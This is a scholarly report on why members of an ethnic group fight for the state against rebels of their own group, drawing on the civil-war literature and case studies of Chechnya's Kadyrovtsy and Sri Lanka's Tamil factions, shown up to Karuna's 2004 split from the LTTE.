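# Ethnic defection and collaboration across identity lines in civil wars

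## What ethnic defection is and why scholars expected little of it

An ethnic civil war is an armed conflict inside a state in which at least one side claims to fight for an ethnic group, usually to win it independence, self-rule or a larger share of power. The rebels recruit from that group and hide among its members. In many of these wars, though, a good number of those fighting the rebels belong to the same group. Political scientists call this ethnic defection. Chechens fought for Russia against Chechen separatists, Tamils for the Sri Lankan government against the Tamil Tigers, and Kurds for Turkey and Iraq against Kurdish guerrillas. In Gaza, Israeli-backed Palestinian militias have fought Hamas.

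Coethnics are members of the same ethnic group. The incumbent is the government or occupying power that an insurgency fights. Collaboration is any help that a person gives to an armed side, from informing on someone to fighting for years. Ethnic defection is armed collaboration across an ethnic line. This report uses "defector" and "collaborator" to describe what someone did, not to judge it.

### Where the definition draws the line

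The standard definition of ethnic defection comes from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas's *Ethnic Defection in Civil War* (2008). As quoted in Voller's *Militias as a tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection*, it covers people who "join organizations explicitly opposed to the national aspirations of the ethnic group" they identify with and then end up fighting their coethnics.

A villager who tells an army patrol where the rebels sleep is collaborating, and the tip may get several people killed, but the villager has not joined an armed group or fought anyone. An informer can also stay anonymous and can stop. A militiaman, as Voller points out, makes his choice where the rebels can see it, and then depends on the incumbent to keep him alive.

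A rebel who throws away his rifle and goes home is a deserter. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, distinguishes government soldiers who desert to avoid danger from those who defect to fight against the side they served. The same distinction applies to rebels. A rebel who surrenders under a government programme is harder to classify. Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues (2015), in *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors*, call this demobilisation, meaning that the fighter quits the war on a promise of benefits, typically in exchange for information. He has collaborated but has not defected in Kalyvas's sense.

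A man who never supported the rebels but joins a government militia when the war reaches his valley still counts as an ethnic defector. The definition depends on which group he identifies with and which organisation he joins, and it does not require any past in the rebellion. The word "defection" fits him badly, since he has not switched sides. His case is important because it means an incumbent can raise a whole force from the rebels' own ethnic group without persuading any rebel to change sides.

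Ethnic defection and side-switching only partly overlap. Most people think of an ethnic defector as someone who fought for the rebels and now fights for the government. But the side-switchers whom Oppenheim and colleagues studied in Colombia crossed an ideological line rather than an ethnic one, moving from left-wing guerrilla groups to right-wing paramilitaries.

Finally, a rebel who fights a rival rebel faction is shooting at coethnics, but he has not defected from the national cause as long as both factions pursue it. Such fighting can lead to defection, however. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Staniland (2012) uses the term "fratricidal flipping" for cases where deadly competition between insurgent factions drives one of them to side with the state. He built the theory on Sunni insurgents in Iraq and examined it against rival explanations in Kashmir and Sri Lanka.

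The phrase "national aspirations" in the definition suggests that an ethnic group has a single set of aspirations, and in practice the rebels usually define them. Many defectors would dispute the rebels' version. Voller concedes that such fighters may believe they are serving their own people, and cites Huseyn Aliyev's suggestion that they often justify themselves by "ethnic responsibility", the defence of the group's values against insurgents who have strayed from them. The definition works well enough for sorting cases, but meeting it does not mean that a defector has stopped caring about the group.

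### The fixed-loyalty thesis

Few people are surprised when fighters change sides in an ideological war. Both sides draw on the same population, so a peasant who joined the communists can later join the government's militia. Oppenheim and colleagues note that scholars find the same behaviour puzzling in ethnic wars.

*Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (Kaufmann 1996) gives the clearest statement of why ethnic defection should be a puzzle. Chaim Kaufmann argued that ethnic civil wars end stably only once the opposing groups live apart, in enclaves that each can defend. He concluded that outsiders should give up trying to restore mixed states and should instead protect people as they move. Nicholas Sambanis, in an empirical critique of the case for partition, traced the argument back to John Mearsheimer and Stephen Van Evera, two scholars of international relations.

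The bleak conclusion depends on a contrast with ideological war. There, each side competes for people whose loyalty can change and is hard to read. In an ethnic war, on Kaufmann's view, loyalty is rigid and everyone can see it, so each side can raise fighters only from its own people. Persuasion drops out, and what remains is a contest for land. Kalyvas found much the same picture across recent research on civil war. Taken apart, it contains at least five assumptions:

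1. People have an ethnic identity before the war starts, and once it starts that identity automatically outranks the others they have, such as clan, class, village or party.
2. The identity stays fixed while the war lasts. If violence changes it at all, violence hardens it.
3. Identity predicts behaviour. Members of a group will support the organisation that claims to represent them.
4. The group acts as one. Its leaders, its fighters and its civilians want the same things, so an analyst can write "the Kurds" or "the Tamils" and mean all of them at once.
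5. Identity is easy to see. Each side knows who belongs to whom, and would have little reason to trust a recruit from across the line.

The thesis does not depend on everyone being an ardent nationalist. A man who cares little about ethnicity still lives among militants of his own group who may punish him for shirking, and enemy gunmen may judge his loyalty by his surname, regardless of his views.

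There is also decent evidence that violence hardens identities. *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity* (Fearon and Laitin 2000) reviewed a set of studies of ethnic violence and found that it tends to make group identities more antagonistic and more rigid. But the review also casts doubt on the assumption that groups act as one, because it suggests that leaders use violence to unite groups that were divided beforehand. In the studies, the most common explanation was that elites provoke violence to gain or keep power, and in several cases they did so because of a conflict between extremists and moderates within the same ethnic group.

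The assumption about visibility has a different problem. Even if an army can see who belongs to an ethnic group, it cannot see which members are rebels. Kalyvas (2006) calls this the identification problem in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, and holds that many ethnic wars have it just as ideological ones do. He repeats a journalist's exchange with an Indian officer in Kashmir who thought that very few militants were left. When asked why the government then needed half a million men there, the officer said it was because "you don't know who they are."

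An army in that position can treat every member of the group as an enemy and try to kill or expel them all. It then has no use for defectors, and Kaufmann's description fits. But if it tries to govern them instead, it needs people who can tell a rebel from his neighbour, and those people are mostly the rebels' coethnics. Responding directly to Kaufmann, Kalyvas argues that in many ethnic wars at least one side, usually the incumbent, wants to control the rival population rather than remove it, and that defection happens when an army actively solicits it.

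This suggests that the fixed-loyalty thesis describes only some ethnic wars. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) make roughly this argument in *Ethnic Cleavages and Irregular War*. They call the thesis the "ethnic war model" and compare it with the wars in Iraq, which commentators called ethnic, and Vietnam, which commentators called ideological despite ethnic divisions throughout the country. Neither war fit the model's predictions. Kalyvas and Kocher argue that some ethnic conflicts do become ethnic wars of the kind Kaufmann describes, while others become almost indistinguishable from ideological civil wars, and that what the state does strongly influences which of these happens.

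### What war changes

Kalyvas's positive argument begins with the claim that many people enter a war long after it has begun and respond to pressures and opportunities that did not exist beforehand. For example, a militia may now pay a wage, a checkpoint may stand on the road to market, or a brother may have died. The fixed-loyalty thesis, by contrast, assumes that members of each group had made up their minds before the war.

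Rebels who claim to speak for a group have to stop its members from helping the enemy. They often do this by killing suspected informers, whose relatives may then defect to take revenge. Kalyvas considers revenge one of the strongest incentives for defection, and the level of earlier insurgent violence one of the two best predictors of where defection occurs. The quarrel behind a defection may also predate the war. In an earlier article, *The Ontology of "Political Violence"*, Kalyvas (2003) argued that what people do on the ground in a civil war often has more to do with local and private conflicts than with the cause the war is officially about. For example, if two families are fighting over a field, one may choose its side in the war mainly because the other has already joined the opposing side.

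Organisations, rather than ethnic groups, recruit, tax and shoot people. An organisation that claims to represent an ethnic group may have the support of most of the group or only a third of it, and may be at war with others that make the same claim. Kalyvas therefore wants scholars to study organisations and to treat their relation to the population as an open question. People can reject such an organisation and still keep their ethnic identity. Kalyvas wrote in his 2006 chapter that defectors typically add a qualifier to their ethnicity, such as "moderate" or "loyal", or shift to another identity without giving up the one they had.

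Motives are still not enough, because a man with a grudge against the rebels also needs an organisation to work with. Kalyvas thinks that ethnic defection can be driven mainly by demand, from an organisation that wants collaborators and can find, arm and protect them. Later scholars disagree about how far the state causes defection. Staniland, whom Voller quotes, thought that the state let defectors in and sheltered them, but that its policy did not trigger the defections. Voller argues that governments often raise militias from the rebels' own group, which he calls defector militias, in order to produce more defection. But he accepts that factional fighting is what usually gives governments their opening, so his position is closer to Staniland's than it sounds.

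Kalyvas's other predictor is territorial control. Irregular war has no front line. It divides a country into places where government troops and officials move safely day and night, places where the insurgents keep them out, and contested ground in between. An armed group that firmly holds a village can protect the people who help it and punish the people who help its enemy. A villager who secretly prefers the other side has nobody to report to and a great deal to lose. Collaboration therefore tends to follow control, whatever people wanted beforehand, and behaviour becomes a poor guide to belief. Kalyvas quotes an account of Hiep Hoa in Vietnam, where a farmer could sit through a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. Each side would then report that at least nine in ten villagers supported it. In an ethnic war, this implies that when an army takes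 a rebel district and stays, some of the inhabitants will begin to work for it, and a few will fight for it, without changing their minds about the national cause.

Much of the testing of this model has concerned violence against civilians rather than defection itself. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, reports that data from the Greek civil war and from Vietnamese hamlets fit its predictions about where armed groups kill selectively, but that other cases fit less well. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, paramilitaries could pick out individual targets in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled, because they got their information mostly from guerrilla defectors. In areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, Israel also used more selective violence than the model predicts. It seems that a much stronger side can obtain collaborators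 in places it does not hold.

Fighters' convictions also matter. Oppenheim and colleagues analysed a survey of former fighters in Colombia and found that those who had joined for ideological reasons were less likely to leave than the rest, though they became more likely to leave if their group betrayed its own principles. Colombia's war was not an ethnic one, so the finding applies to ethnic defection only by analogy, but it is a reason to doubt that control and incentives explain everything.

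### How often is "often"?

Kalyvas concluded that defection from ethnic rebel organisations is more common than widely thought. This is a modest claim, because the prevailing view was that it almost never happened. Any stronger claim would have to specify the group of which defectors are a share.

Suppose that an ethnic group has a million members, of whom 10,000 fight for the rebels and 5,000 for the government. The 5,000 defectors are half of one percent of the group but a third of its members under arms. In a list of ethnic wars that records only whether defection occurred, this war would be coded the same way if there had been fifty defectors. A writer could therefore use accurate figures to make defection look either rare or normal.

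The right measure depends on the question. Counting wars is enough to show whether recruitment across an ethnic line is possible at all, since a handful of well-documented cases would prove that it is. The share of armed men is a better guide to who is doing the fighting. To learn whether ethnicity restrains people, researchers would want to compare the share of the group that defected, or better, the share of those with a real chance to defect who did so, with the same figure for a war with no ethnic line to cross. Only that comparison would really test the fixed-loyalty thesis, and it is by far the hardest to make.

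Voller cites a finding that incumbents in 61 countries used militias alongside their regular forces between 1982 and 2007. Oppenheim and colleagues cite a finding that governments used militias against insurgents in nearly two-thirds of civil wars since 1989. Neither figure measures how many militia members were fighting their coethnics, because a government can fill a militia with its own ethnic supporters and many civil wars are not ethnic.

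The count of defectors is also unreliable. Kalyvas's definition requires fighting, but a militia's roll lists everyone who signed up. Voller observes that members of defector militias often deal secretly with the insurgents or rejoin them.

Collaborators can have a large effect even when they are a small share of the population. Kalyvas cites an estimate that between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people to betrayal within its own ranks than to German action. He also notes that by 1983 the communist government of Afghanistan had placed 1,300 agents inside insurgent units. These collaborators were a tiny fraction of the French or Afghan population, and most were spies and informers, so they fall short of ethnic defection as Kalyvas defines it.

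## Chechnya: the former rebels who fought for Russia

Chechnya is a small, mostly Muslim republic on Russia's southern edge that declared independence when the Soviet Union collapsed. The Russian army invaded in 1994 and withdrew in 1996, after a war that killed tens of thousands of Chechens, most of them civilians. It came back in 1999 and won, in large part by getting Chechens, many of them former rebels, to fight the rebels.

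Chechnya is where one would most expect the fixed-loyalty thesis to hold. Chechens had just fought a war of independence and forced out a much larger Russian army, and the army that returned in 1999 was the same one that had shelled Chechen villages a few years before.

### A mufti changes sides

Akhmat Kadyrov studied Islamic theology in Soviet Uzbekistan and in Jordan. In the first war he fought alongside the separatists and declared jihad on Russia. Between the wars he was Chechnya's grand mufti, its highest Islamic authority, and defended the Sufi Islam that prevails in the region.

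*Defected and Loyal?* (Souleimanov, Aliyev and Ratelle, 2016) describes independent Chechnya as a ruined country with hardly any jobs, where some heroes of the first war refused to obey the president, Aslan Maskhadov. A vocal minority of Salafi jihadists, led by the commander Shamil Basayev, wanted a strict Islamic state across the North Caucasus and rejected Maskhadov's secular government as godless. Kadyrov stubbornly opposed the jihadists, and in May 1999 an attempt on his life killed five of his bodyguards, including three of his nephews.

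That August, Basayev led an invasion of neighbouring Dagestan, which failed in less than a month. In September, bombs in apartment buildings in Russian cities killed 300 people, and many people believed they were the jihadists' revenge. The Russian government used both events to justify a new war. Kadyrov broke with Maskhadov's leadership and handed Gudermes, Chechnya's second city, to the Russian army without a fight. He said he was trying to save the Chechen people from annihilation. He may have had other motives, but this is a nationalist argument of the kind Aliyev calls "ethnic responsibility".

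In 2000 Vladimir Putin appointed Kadyrov to head the pro-Russian administration. Putin said openly that one reason was Kadyrov's "contacts with the people who were still putting up resistance against us". Three years later Kadyrov won a presidential election that international observers criticised. In *Kadyrov's Chechnya*, Linderman and Harvey (2025) note that many Chechens regarded his change of sides as a betrayal, while Moscow presented it as reconciliation.

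His militia, the Kadyrovtsy ("Kadyrov's men"), began as a presidential security service with no formal legal status. It was soon mainly fighting the insurgents, and in 2004 the Russian Interior Ministry legalised it. Other Chechen units also served Moscow, including riot police and two army battalions, Vostok and Zapad. Russian forces handed over to these units gradually. In 2002 a local observer quoted by Souleimanov and colleagues noticed that, as of recently, only Chechens carried out raids with the district military command. By about 2005 the pro-Moscow Chechen units had replaced Russian troops as the main counterinsurgent force, though around 80,000 Russian soldiers were still in the republic to support them.

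Assassins killed Akhmat Kadyrov at a Victory Day parade in 2004. His son Ramzan quickly became first deputy prime minister and, in 2007, president of Chechnya.

### How many of them had been rebels

In 2001 Russia's deputy prosecutor, General Vladimir Kolesnikov, gave the best-known estimate of how many former insurgents served in the Chechen Interior Ministry, which runs the police. Citing internal sources, he put their share at 60 percent of the ministry's ranks in Grozny, the capital, and 80 percent in some districts. He complained to a newspaper that the ministry's local divisions often recruited through clans and did not properly check whether the men had belonged to illegal armed groups. The year before, the Russian interior minister, Vladimir Rushaylo, had inspected Kadyrov's men and remarked that everybody was there except Basayev and Khattab, another notorious jihadist commander.

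Kolesnikov's figures need some care. They concern the police in 2001, when the Kadyrovtsy had no legal status, and he wanted stricter vetting, which gave him a reason to favor a high number. It is also unclear whom he counted as a former insurgent. The separatists had wide support in the first war, so many Chechen men could have fought for them in 1995, stayed at home in 1999 and then joined the police without defecting from the second rebellion.

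Still, nobody seems to dispute that former insurgents made up a large share of the Kadyrovtsy. Souleimanov and colleagues conclude that they were the majority. The political scientist Jason Lyall wrote in *Ethnic identity and insurgent violence* (2010) that some 20,000 men had defected to the Russian side and left the insurgency "a hollow shell", though he did not explain where the number came from.

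Rebel fighters usually followed their commander when he defected, and they usually belonged to his clan. A few dozen commanders could therefore account for thousands of defectors, which is why Kadyrov's contacts were so useful to Putin.

### Why they crossed

The most basic motive for joining the Kadyrovtsy was to stay alive. In the first years of the war the Russian army did not know who the insurgents were, so it carried out sweeps, known in Russian as *zachistki*, in which it surrounded whole villages and treated almost every male between 16 and 60 as a suspect. Many of the men soldiers took away never came back, and some of their bodies later turned up in mass graves with signs of torture. Belonging to the Kadyrovtsy protected a man and his family from these sweeps.

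Rebels who were tired of the war could be much safer fighting for Russia than going home. Russia declared amnesties, but federal forces distrusted the men who accepted them and kept detaining dozens of former insurgents every month in sweeps. These sweeps also drove thousands of other Chechens to join the insurgents, because custom required them to avenge their relatives.

Some men joined out of hostility to the people they had fought beside. Like Kadyrov, they believed the jihadists had hijacked a national movement, or held personal grievances against them. Rivalry between rebel factions is a common reason for rebels to join a government militia, and such rivalry was widespread in Chechnya before the second war began.

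Blood feud was another motive. Under Chechen custom, the relatives of a murdered man may take revenge on the killer or his kin, even years later, so a man whose blood enemies were among the insurgents needed armed allies. In one account that Souleimanov and colleagues reproduce, Ramzan Kadyrov's people checked such a recruit's story. If it was true, they let him bring along three more people, usually relatives, and gave him an identity card, a weapon and often a car. They told him that nobody would touch him as long as he obeyed every order. If the story was false, they killed him and the three relatives.

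Pay also mattered a great deal, because there was so little other work. Lyall summarizes the motives as "disillusionment, greed, and intimidation". No one has measured how many men acted on each motive, and a single recruit could easily have had several. For example, a young man might have loathed the jihadists, needed the wage and had a brother in a detention camp.

### The surrender of Magomed Khambiyev

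The Kadyrovtsy intimidated insurgents mainly through their relatives. They concentrated on insurgent leaders, because a leader who gave up would probably bring his fighters with him and would demoralise the rest.

General Magomed Khambiyev was Maskhadov's defence minister and closest associate. Chechen paramilitaries and federal forces tried and failed to catch him. The Kadyrovtsy then seized around 40 of his relatives (as many as 200 by some estimates) and threatened to kill them unless he surrendered. The authorities negotiated with the elders of his clan, and he gave himself up in March 2004.

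The Russian human rights organisation Memorial, which monitored the violence in the North Caucasus, thought Khambiyev had no other choice. It considered Chechen opinion as much as his feelings. If he had held out, it reasoned, he would have been sacrificing his relatives' freedom and lives to keep his own freedom, and the Chechen public would have found that incomprehensible or unacceptable.

This counts against the fixed-loyalty thesis, which implies that loyalty to the nation would come before loyalty to the clan. If Memorial was right, Chechens expected a commander who could not serve both to choose his clan, so Khambiyev did what his own society thought decent, even though it helped Russia.

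Surrender alone does not make a rebel an ethnic defector. But the Kadyrovtsy also threatened the relatives of ordinary insurgents, and Souleimanov and colleagues write that this pressure led insurgents to switch sides more often than simply to stop fighting. When the threats failed, relatives disappeared or died.

The threats sometimes failed. The Kadyrovtsy also captured relatives of Maskhadov, including his sisters, who were in their late seventies, but he did not give in. His refusal fits the view that loyalties are fixed, though he seems to have been unusual among the leaders who faced this choice.

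### How the militia kept its recruits

A man who joined under threat may leave as soon as the threat weakens, taking a weapon and a good knowledge of the militia. This return to the side he first left is called double defection, and it has troubled other militias too. During the Iraqi government's offensive in Basra in March 2008, about 1,000 militiamen, some of them earlier defectors, went over to the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr. A militia usually has no working legal code for punishing deserters, as an army does, and little ideology with which to indoctrinate recruits, as an insurgent group can.

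Yet Souleimanov and colleagues' interviewees said that former insurgents in the Kadyrovtsy almost never rejoined the insurgency. The study attributes this to three practices, which it dates to 2000–2005.

Interviewees described collective punishment as the most common way of keeping side-switchers loyal. If a side-switcher rejoined the insurgents, or merely gave them food, medicine, clothing or information, the Kadyrovtsy could kill him and his relatives. Russian soldiers would have struggled to do this because, unlike the Kadyrovtsy, they did not know who was related to whom. Clans responded by policing themselves. Former commanders watched their own kinsmen, since many others could be killed if one man helped the insurgents again.

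New recruits also had to kill, which Chechens called "taking blood upon oneself". The authorities ordered the recruit to execute an insurgent, or a relative or supporter of one, usually during a sweep or in a detention camp and sometimes in his own village. Often the victim was only a suspect. Commanders normally forbade new men to wear masks, so that everyone could see who had done it, and when the killing took place inside a camp they leaked the killer's name to the victim's community. The recruit and his relatives then had a blood feud with the victim's family. Many of those who had joined unwillingly had hoped to avoid bloodshed, and some still sympathised with the insurgents, but after the killing they could not go back.

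Similarly, when a side-switcher killed an insurgent in a firefight, the dead man's family learned who was responsible. Sometimes the authorities revealed the side-switcher's identity by giving him a public award, with money or an apartment, which interviewees called "the kiss of death". In other cases the news spread as village rumour. Many of these raids took place in remote, forested mountains with no bystanders, so the study argues that only a deliberate leak could explain how families learned the names.

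To explain why this worked, Souleimanov and colleagues borrow from the economist Eli Berman, who models a fighter as weighing what he gains by staying loyal against what he gains by leaving. Armed groups usually keep fighters by paying them better, but the Kadyrovtsy made leaving more dangerous, mostly for relatives who could not flee. A side-switcher could return to the mountains and survive there for years, but his parents and brothers would still be in the village, where the Kadyrovtsy could kill them for his disloyalty. The families of people he had killed could also take revenge on his relatives, which most did not dare to do while he served in a force that would strike back.

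The evidence for this account is thinner than its detail suggests. Souleimanov and colleagues interviewed 23 people between 2007 and 2014: three former members of the Kadyrovtsy or the Chechen police, 12 Chechen émigrés (some of them relatives of fighters), three scholars, two human rights workers and three journalists. They held the interviews in Moscow and in European and Turkish cities, never in Chechnya. Interviewees refused to be recorded, so the researchers took notes, and they gave most interviewees pseudonyms. They acknowledge that the sample is not representative, which could hardly have been avoided given what might happen to anyone who talked.

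People who left the Kadyrovtsy and fled abroad are also unlikely to be typical of those who stayed. The interviewees largely agreed with one another, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they were repeating stories circulating in the diaspora than if each had separate knowledge. The deliberate leaks after combat are the least certain part, and the study acknowledges having no hard data on them.

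There is also no count of double defections. The interviewees believed they "almost never" happened, but the authorities had every reason to hide cases. Even if the interviewees were right, the three practices may not be the only reason. The insurgents were losing, and few people return to a losing side. Souleimanov and colleagues accept that the rebels' weakness helped prevent double defection, because a man who went back would have found little popular support and nowhere to hide his family.

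Other sources support the central claim that Chechen forces punished families. Human Rights Watch's *What Your Children Do Will Touch Upon You* (2009) attributed 25 punitive house burnings to Chechen law enforcement between June 2008 and March 2009, ten of them in Kurchaloi district. The targets were families of alleged insurgents, so these cases show pressure on active rebels rather than on people who had switched sides. The practice continued after the war. In Meduza's *A perfect breeding ground for radicalization* (2022), the human rights advocate Igor Kalyapin called the targeting of relatives largely specific to Kadyrov's administration and blamed the federal authorities for ignoring it.

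Souleimanov and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise. Few societies have both strong clans and a living custom of blood revenge. But Chechnya is not the only place where recruits have been forced to commit crimes that their own people would not forgive. The Mozambican rebel movement RENAMO made captured children kill their relatives in front of other villagers, so that the children would have no home to return to.

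### What happened after the sweeps

Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, tried to measure whether it made a difference to Russia that the men searching a village were Chechen. Lyall compared how often insurgents attacked after sweeps by Russian soldiers and after sweeps by pro-Russian Chechen units, using sweeps carried out between 2000 and 2005. In both kinds, troops surrounded a settlement, checked papers, searched houses, and detained, killed or drove out suspected insurgents. The Chechen sweeps typically involved several hundred soldiers and lasted three to five days.

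A raw comparison could be misleading, because the two forces may have swept different sorts of places. Lyall therefore used matching, which pairs each village swept by one force with a village swept by the other that looked similar beforehand, and compares only those pairs. If the paired villages were alike in the respects that the researcher can measure, a difference in later attacks is more likely to come from which force carried out the sweep.

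Insurgent attacks were about 40 percent lower after Chechen sweeps than after similar Russian-only ones. After the Russian sweeps, attacks rose by 7 percent, and the insurgents also retaliated much sooner. Attacks therefore probably fell by somewhat less than 40 percent from their level before a Chechen sweep. For example, if both kinds of village had 100 attacks beforehand, the Russian-swept ones would have had 107 afterwards and the Chechen-swept ones about 64, which is 40 percent fewer.

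Lyall's main explanation is what he calls a coethnicity advantage. Chechen soldiers belonged to the same dense networks of kin and acquaintances as the villagers, so they were better at identifying insurgents. They could also make threats that people believed, typically to kidnap and torture a suspected insurgent's relatives if he did not stop fighting. These threats were presumably more credible because the soldiers knew where the relatives lived.

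Lyall also suggests that prior experience as an insurgent may have contributed. A former rebel of any ethnicity would know the insurgents' hideouts, habits and faces. An incumbent could recruit any member of the ethnic group if shared ethnicity explains the advantage, but would need actual side-switchers if experience explains it. Comparing units of former rebels with units of Chechens who had never rebelled would help separate the two explanations, but in Chechnya the same person usually had both advantages. Lyall describes his evidence for the coethnicity advantage as tentative.

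He considered two other explanations for the result. Insurgents might have held their fire out of solidarity with fellow Chechens, or the Chechen units might have used different tactics. He found the pattern hard to reconcile with either.

Other problems are harder to dismiss. Matching accounts only for measured differences. If commanders sent Chechen units to villages where those units already had informers, attacks might have fallen there anyway. Chechen forces also took over more of the work as the war went on and the insurgency weakened, so a good comparison has to pair sweeps from the same period. Insurgents may have moved on after a Chechen sweep and attacked somewhere else. People living under the Kadyrovtsy may also have been afraid to report attacks, so the count of attacks could be too low. None of this shows that the finding is wrong, and a gap of 40 percent leaves some room for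 error, but I trust its direction more than its exact size.

Souleimanov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Russian sweeps endangered everyone, so a family gained little by staying out of the war. Chechen units could identify the households that sheltered rebels, which made helping the insurgents more dangerous and staying neutral somewhat safer. Many civilians who had supported the rebels stopped. Souleimanov and colleagues also consider indiscriminate Russian violence counterproductive, but the evidence on this conflicts. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, compared shelled Chechen villages with similar villages that were not shelled and found fewer insurgent attacks after the shelling, so indiscriminate violence may also have suppressed some attacks.

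The defectors were useful to Russia because they were Chechen. They spoke the language, knew the families, and understood what a blood feud would do to a recruit. These ties helped the incumbent find rebels, threaten them, and keep those who had changed sides, whereas the fixed-loyalty thesis holds that such ties stop people from changing sides. Ethnicity may be too broad an explanation for this advantage. A Chechen from a distant valley would have shared the villagers' language but would not have known whose son was missing. Much of the advantage probably came from kinship and local acquaintance, which in Chechnya were mostly within the ethnic group.

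By the late 2000s the war of secession in Chechnya had become a less intense struggle among Chechens, and the republic had less insurgent violence than nearby Dagestan, Ingushetia or Kabardino-Balkaria. Part of the violence had moved. After suicide bombers attacked the Moscow metro in 2010, Lyall observed that the remaining insurgents had gone to Ingushetia and Dagestan to operate more freely, and that they were still gaining a few recruits because of the militia's brutality.

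### Chechens on both sides in Ukraine

After 2014 that struggle reached Ukraine, where the Kadyrovtsy fought Chechen units on the Ukrainian side, whose members regard Russia as the main enemy and Kadyrov's government as its puppet. When Russia launched its full invasion in 2022, Ramzan Kadyrov sent some of his most trusted units and then created new ones, eight by late 2023 according to Youngman's *Chechnya's war on Ukraine*. Kadyrov claimed in mid-2024 that Chechnya had sent 45,000 people, but Youngman thinks the figure is probably inflated, and it includes non-Chechens who merely trained in the republic.

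The Kadyrovtsy took part in the early Russian advances, including the one on Mariupol. From late 2022 they worked mostly in the rear, policing occupied territory and guarding the border. Youngman found little evidence that they had directly fought the pro-Ukrainian Chechens in this phase. Most of these Chechens now serve in the Ukrainian armed forces and may have less say over where they fight. Both sides may also want to avoid starting feuds that would draw in their families at home. Kadyrov said in August 2022 that blood feuds restrain "aggression and recklessness" between Chechens on opposite sides. His father's militia had used the same custom to bind recruits to the war against the rebels.

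Recruitment has been difficult from the start. Joining the Kadyrovtsy had long offered young men a living and some security, but it is less attractive when it means going to the front. The authorities have filled gaps with non-Chechens, transfers between units and forced conscription.

### Kadyrov's rule in late 2026

Ramzan Kadyrov is still in power. He officially won 99.85 percent of the vote in the latest election, according to Kommersant's report of 5 October, *Рамзан Кадыров вступил в должность главы Чечни на новый срок* (2026). That figure is weak evidence of what Chechens think. Before the vote, *Ритуал для Кремля. Как Чечня готовится к переизбранию Кадырова* (Kildiyarova, 2026) reported that Chechnya has no independent election observers and that human rights groups have documented forced turnout for years.

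The Kadyrovtsy formally belong to Russia's national guard, but Linderman and Harvey argue that they are loyal first to Kadyrov, and that Kadyrov's own loyalty to Moscow is conditional. Moscow reportedly contributed around $6.5 billion a year to Chechnya as of 2022, some of which paid the militia. The methods that prevented double defection also help explain the arrangement, because a recruit who had killed for the Kadyrovs depended on them for protection, and on Russia only through them.

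It is unclear who could inherit that loyalty. The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *The Chechen Choice* (August 2026) notes frequent reports that Kadyrov's health is failing and considers who might succeed him. His relatives already hold important posts. According to Caucasian Knot's *Главный клан Кавказа*, a nephew has become deputy prime minister and an adviser on the security forces, and a son received the title of Hero of Chechnya at 15.

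## Sri Lanka: Karuna and the Tamil groups that joined the state

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE, or Tamil Tigers) fought the Sri Lankan government from 1983 to 2009 for an independent Tamil state in the north and east of the island. They also attacked other Tamil armed groups, including almost all of those that later worked for the government. Staniland points out that defection varied between groups and over time, which makes the war a useful test of his theory of fratricidal flipping.

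Tamils are the majority in the north and east but a small minority nationally. According to Joanne Richards's *An Institutional History of the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE)* (2014), Sri Lankan Tamils made up 11.2 percent of the population in the 2012 census. The Sinhalese, who dominated the government, make up about three quarters.

### The Tigers' first rivals

In the early 1980s, young Tamils who wanted to fight could choose among several armed groups. Besides the LTTE, the main ones were the Tamil Eelam Liberation Organization (TELO), the Eelam People's Revolutionary Liberation Front (EPRLF), the People's Liberation Organization of Tamil Eelam (PLOTE) and the Eelam Revolutionary Organization of Students (EROS). In 1985 the LTTE joined a common front with TELO, the EPRLF and EROS.

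The front lasted about a year. In April and May 1986 the LTTE attacked TELO and killed its leader, Sri Sabaratnam, along with more than a hundred of his men. In December it attacked the EPRLF. PLOTE, which the LTTE had also threatened, shut down its operations in the north.

The survivors worked with India before turning to the Sri Lankan government. Indian troops landed in 1987 to enforce a peace accord and were soon at war with the LTTE. TELO and the EPRLF cooperated with the troops, and the EPRLF ran a provincial government in the north-east under Indian protection. The Indians left in March 1990. That June, the EPRLF's leader, K. Padmanabha, and other members of the group were murdered in Chennai, India. Jaffna Monitor's *CID Questions Douglas Devananda Over Azad Maulana’s Account* (2026) mentions the killings.

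The same month, war resumed between the LTTE and the government, and several of the older groups sided with the Sri Lankan army. Their members pointed out LTTE suspects, guarded towns and fought beside soldiers. PLOTE worked mostly around the town of Vavuniya, and the Eelam People's Democratic Party (EPDP) on the islands off Jaffna. The EPDP's leader, Douglas Devananda, had earlier left the EPRLF. He survived repeated assassination attempts and became a cabinet minister.

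These groups kept the word "Eelam" in their names while they worked for a government that was fighting to prevent an independent Tamil state. Several also ran in elections and asked for more Tamil self-rule. They seem to have broken with the LTTE much more completely than with Tamil nationalism.

### Karuna's break with the LTTE

The most damaging defection came from inside the LTTE. Vinayagamoorthy Muralitharan, who fought under the name Karuna, commanded its forces in Batticaloa and Ampara, two districts on the east coast. The journalist D.B.S. Jeyaraj, who has written about the split at length for Sri Lanka's *Daily Mirror*, credits him with turning the war around in the late 1990s. The army was then advancing through the Vanni, the northern mainland where the LTTE had its headquarters. The LTTE's leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, called for help, and Karuna brought an infantry division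 from the east, stopped the army and helped retake the lost ground. In gratitude, Prabhakaran let Karuna run the east largely as he pleased.

A ceasefire that Norway brokered in February 2002 ended this arrangement. LTTE leaders from the Vanni could now visit the east, and Prabhakaran began to receive unflattering reports about Karuna, his commander there. He kept summoning Karuna to the Vanni to answer questions, but Karuna was afraid of the LTTE's intelligence chief, Pottu Amman, and stayed in the east. Prabhakaran finally arranged for a helicopter to collect him. Karuna instead held a news conference on 3 March 2004 and declared the eastern Tigers independent of the Vanni.

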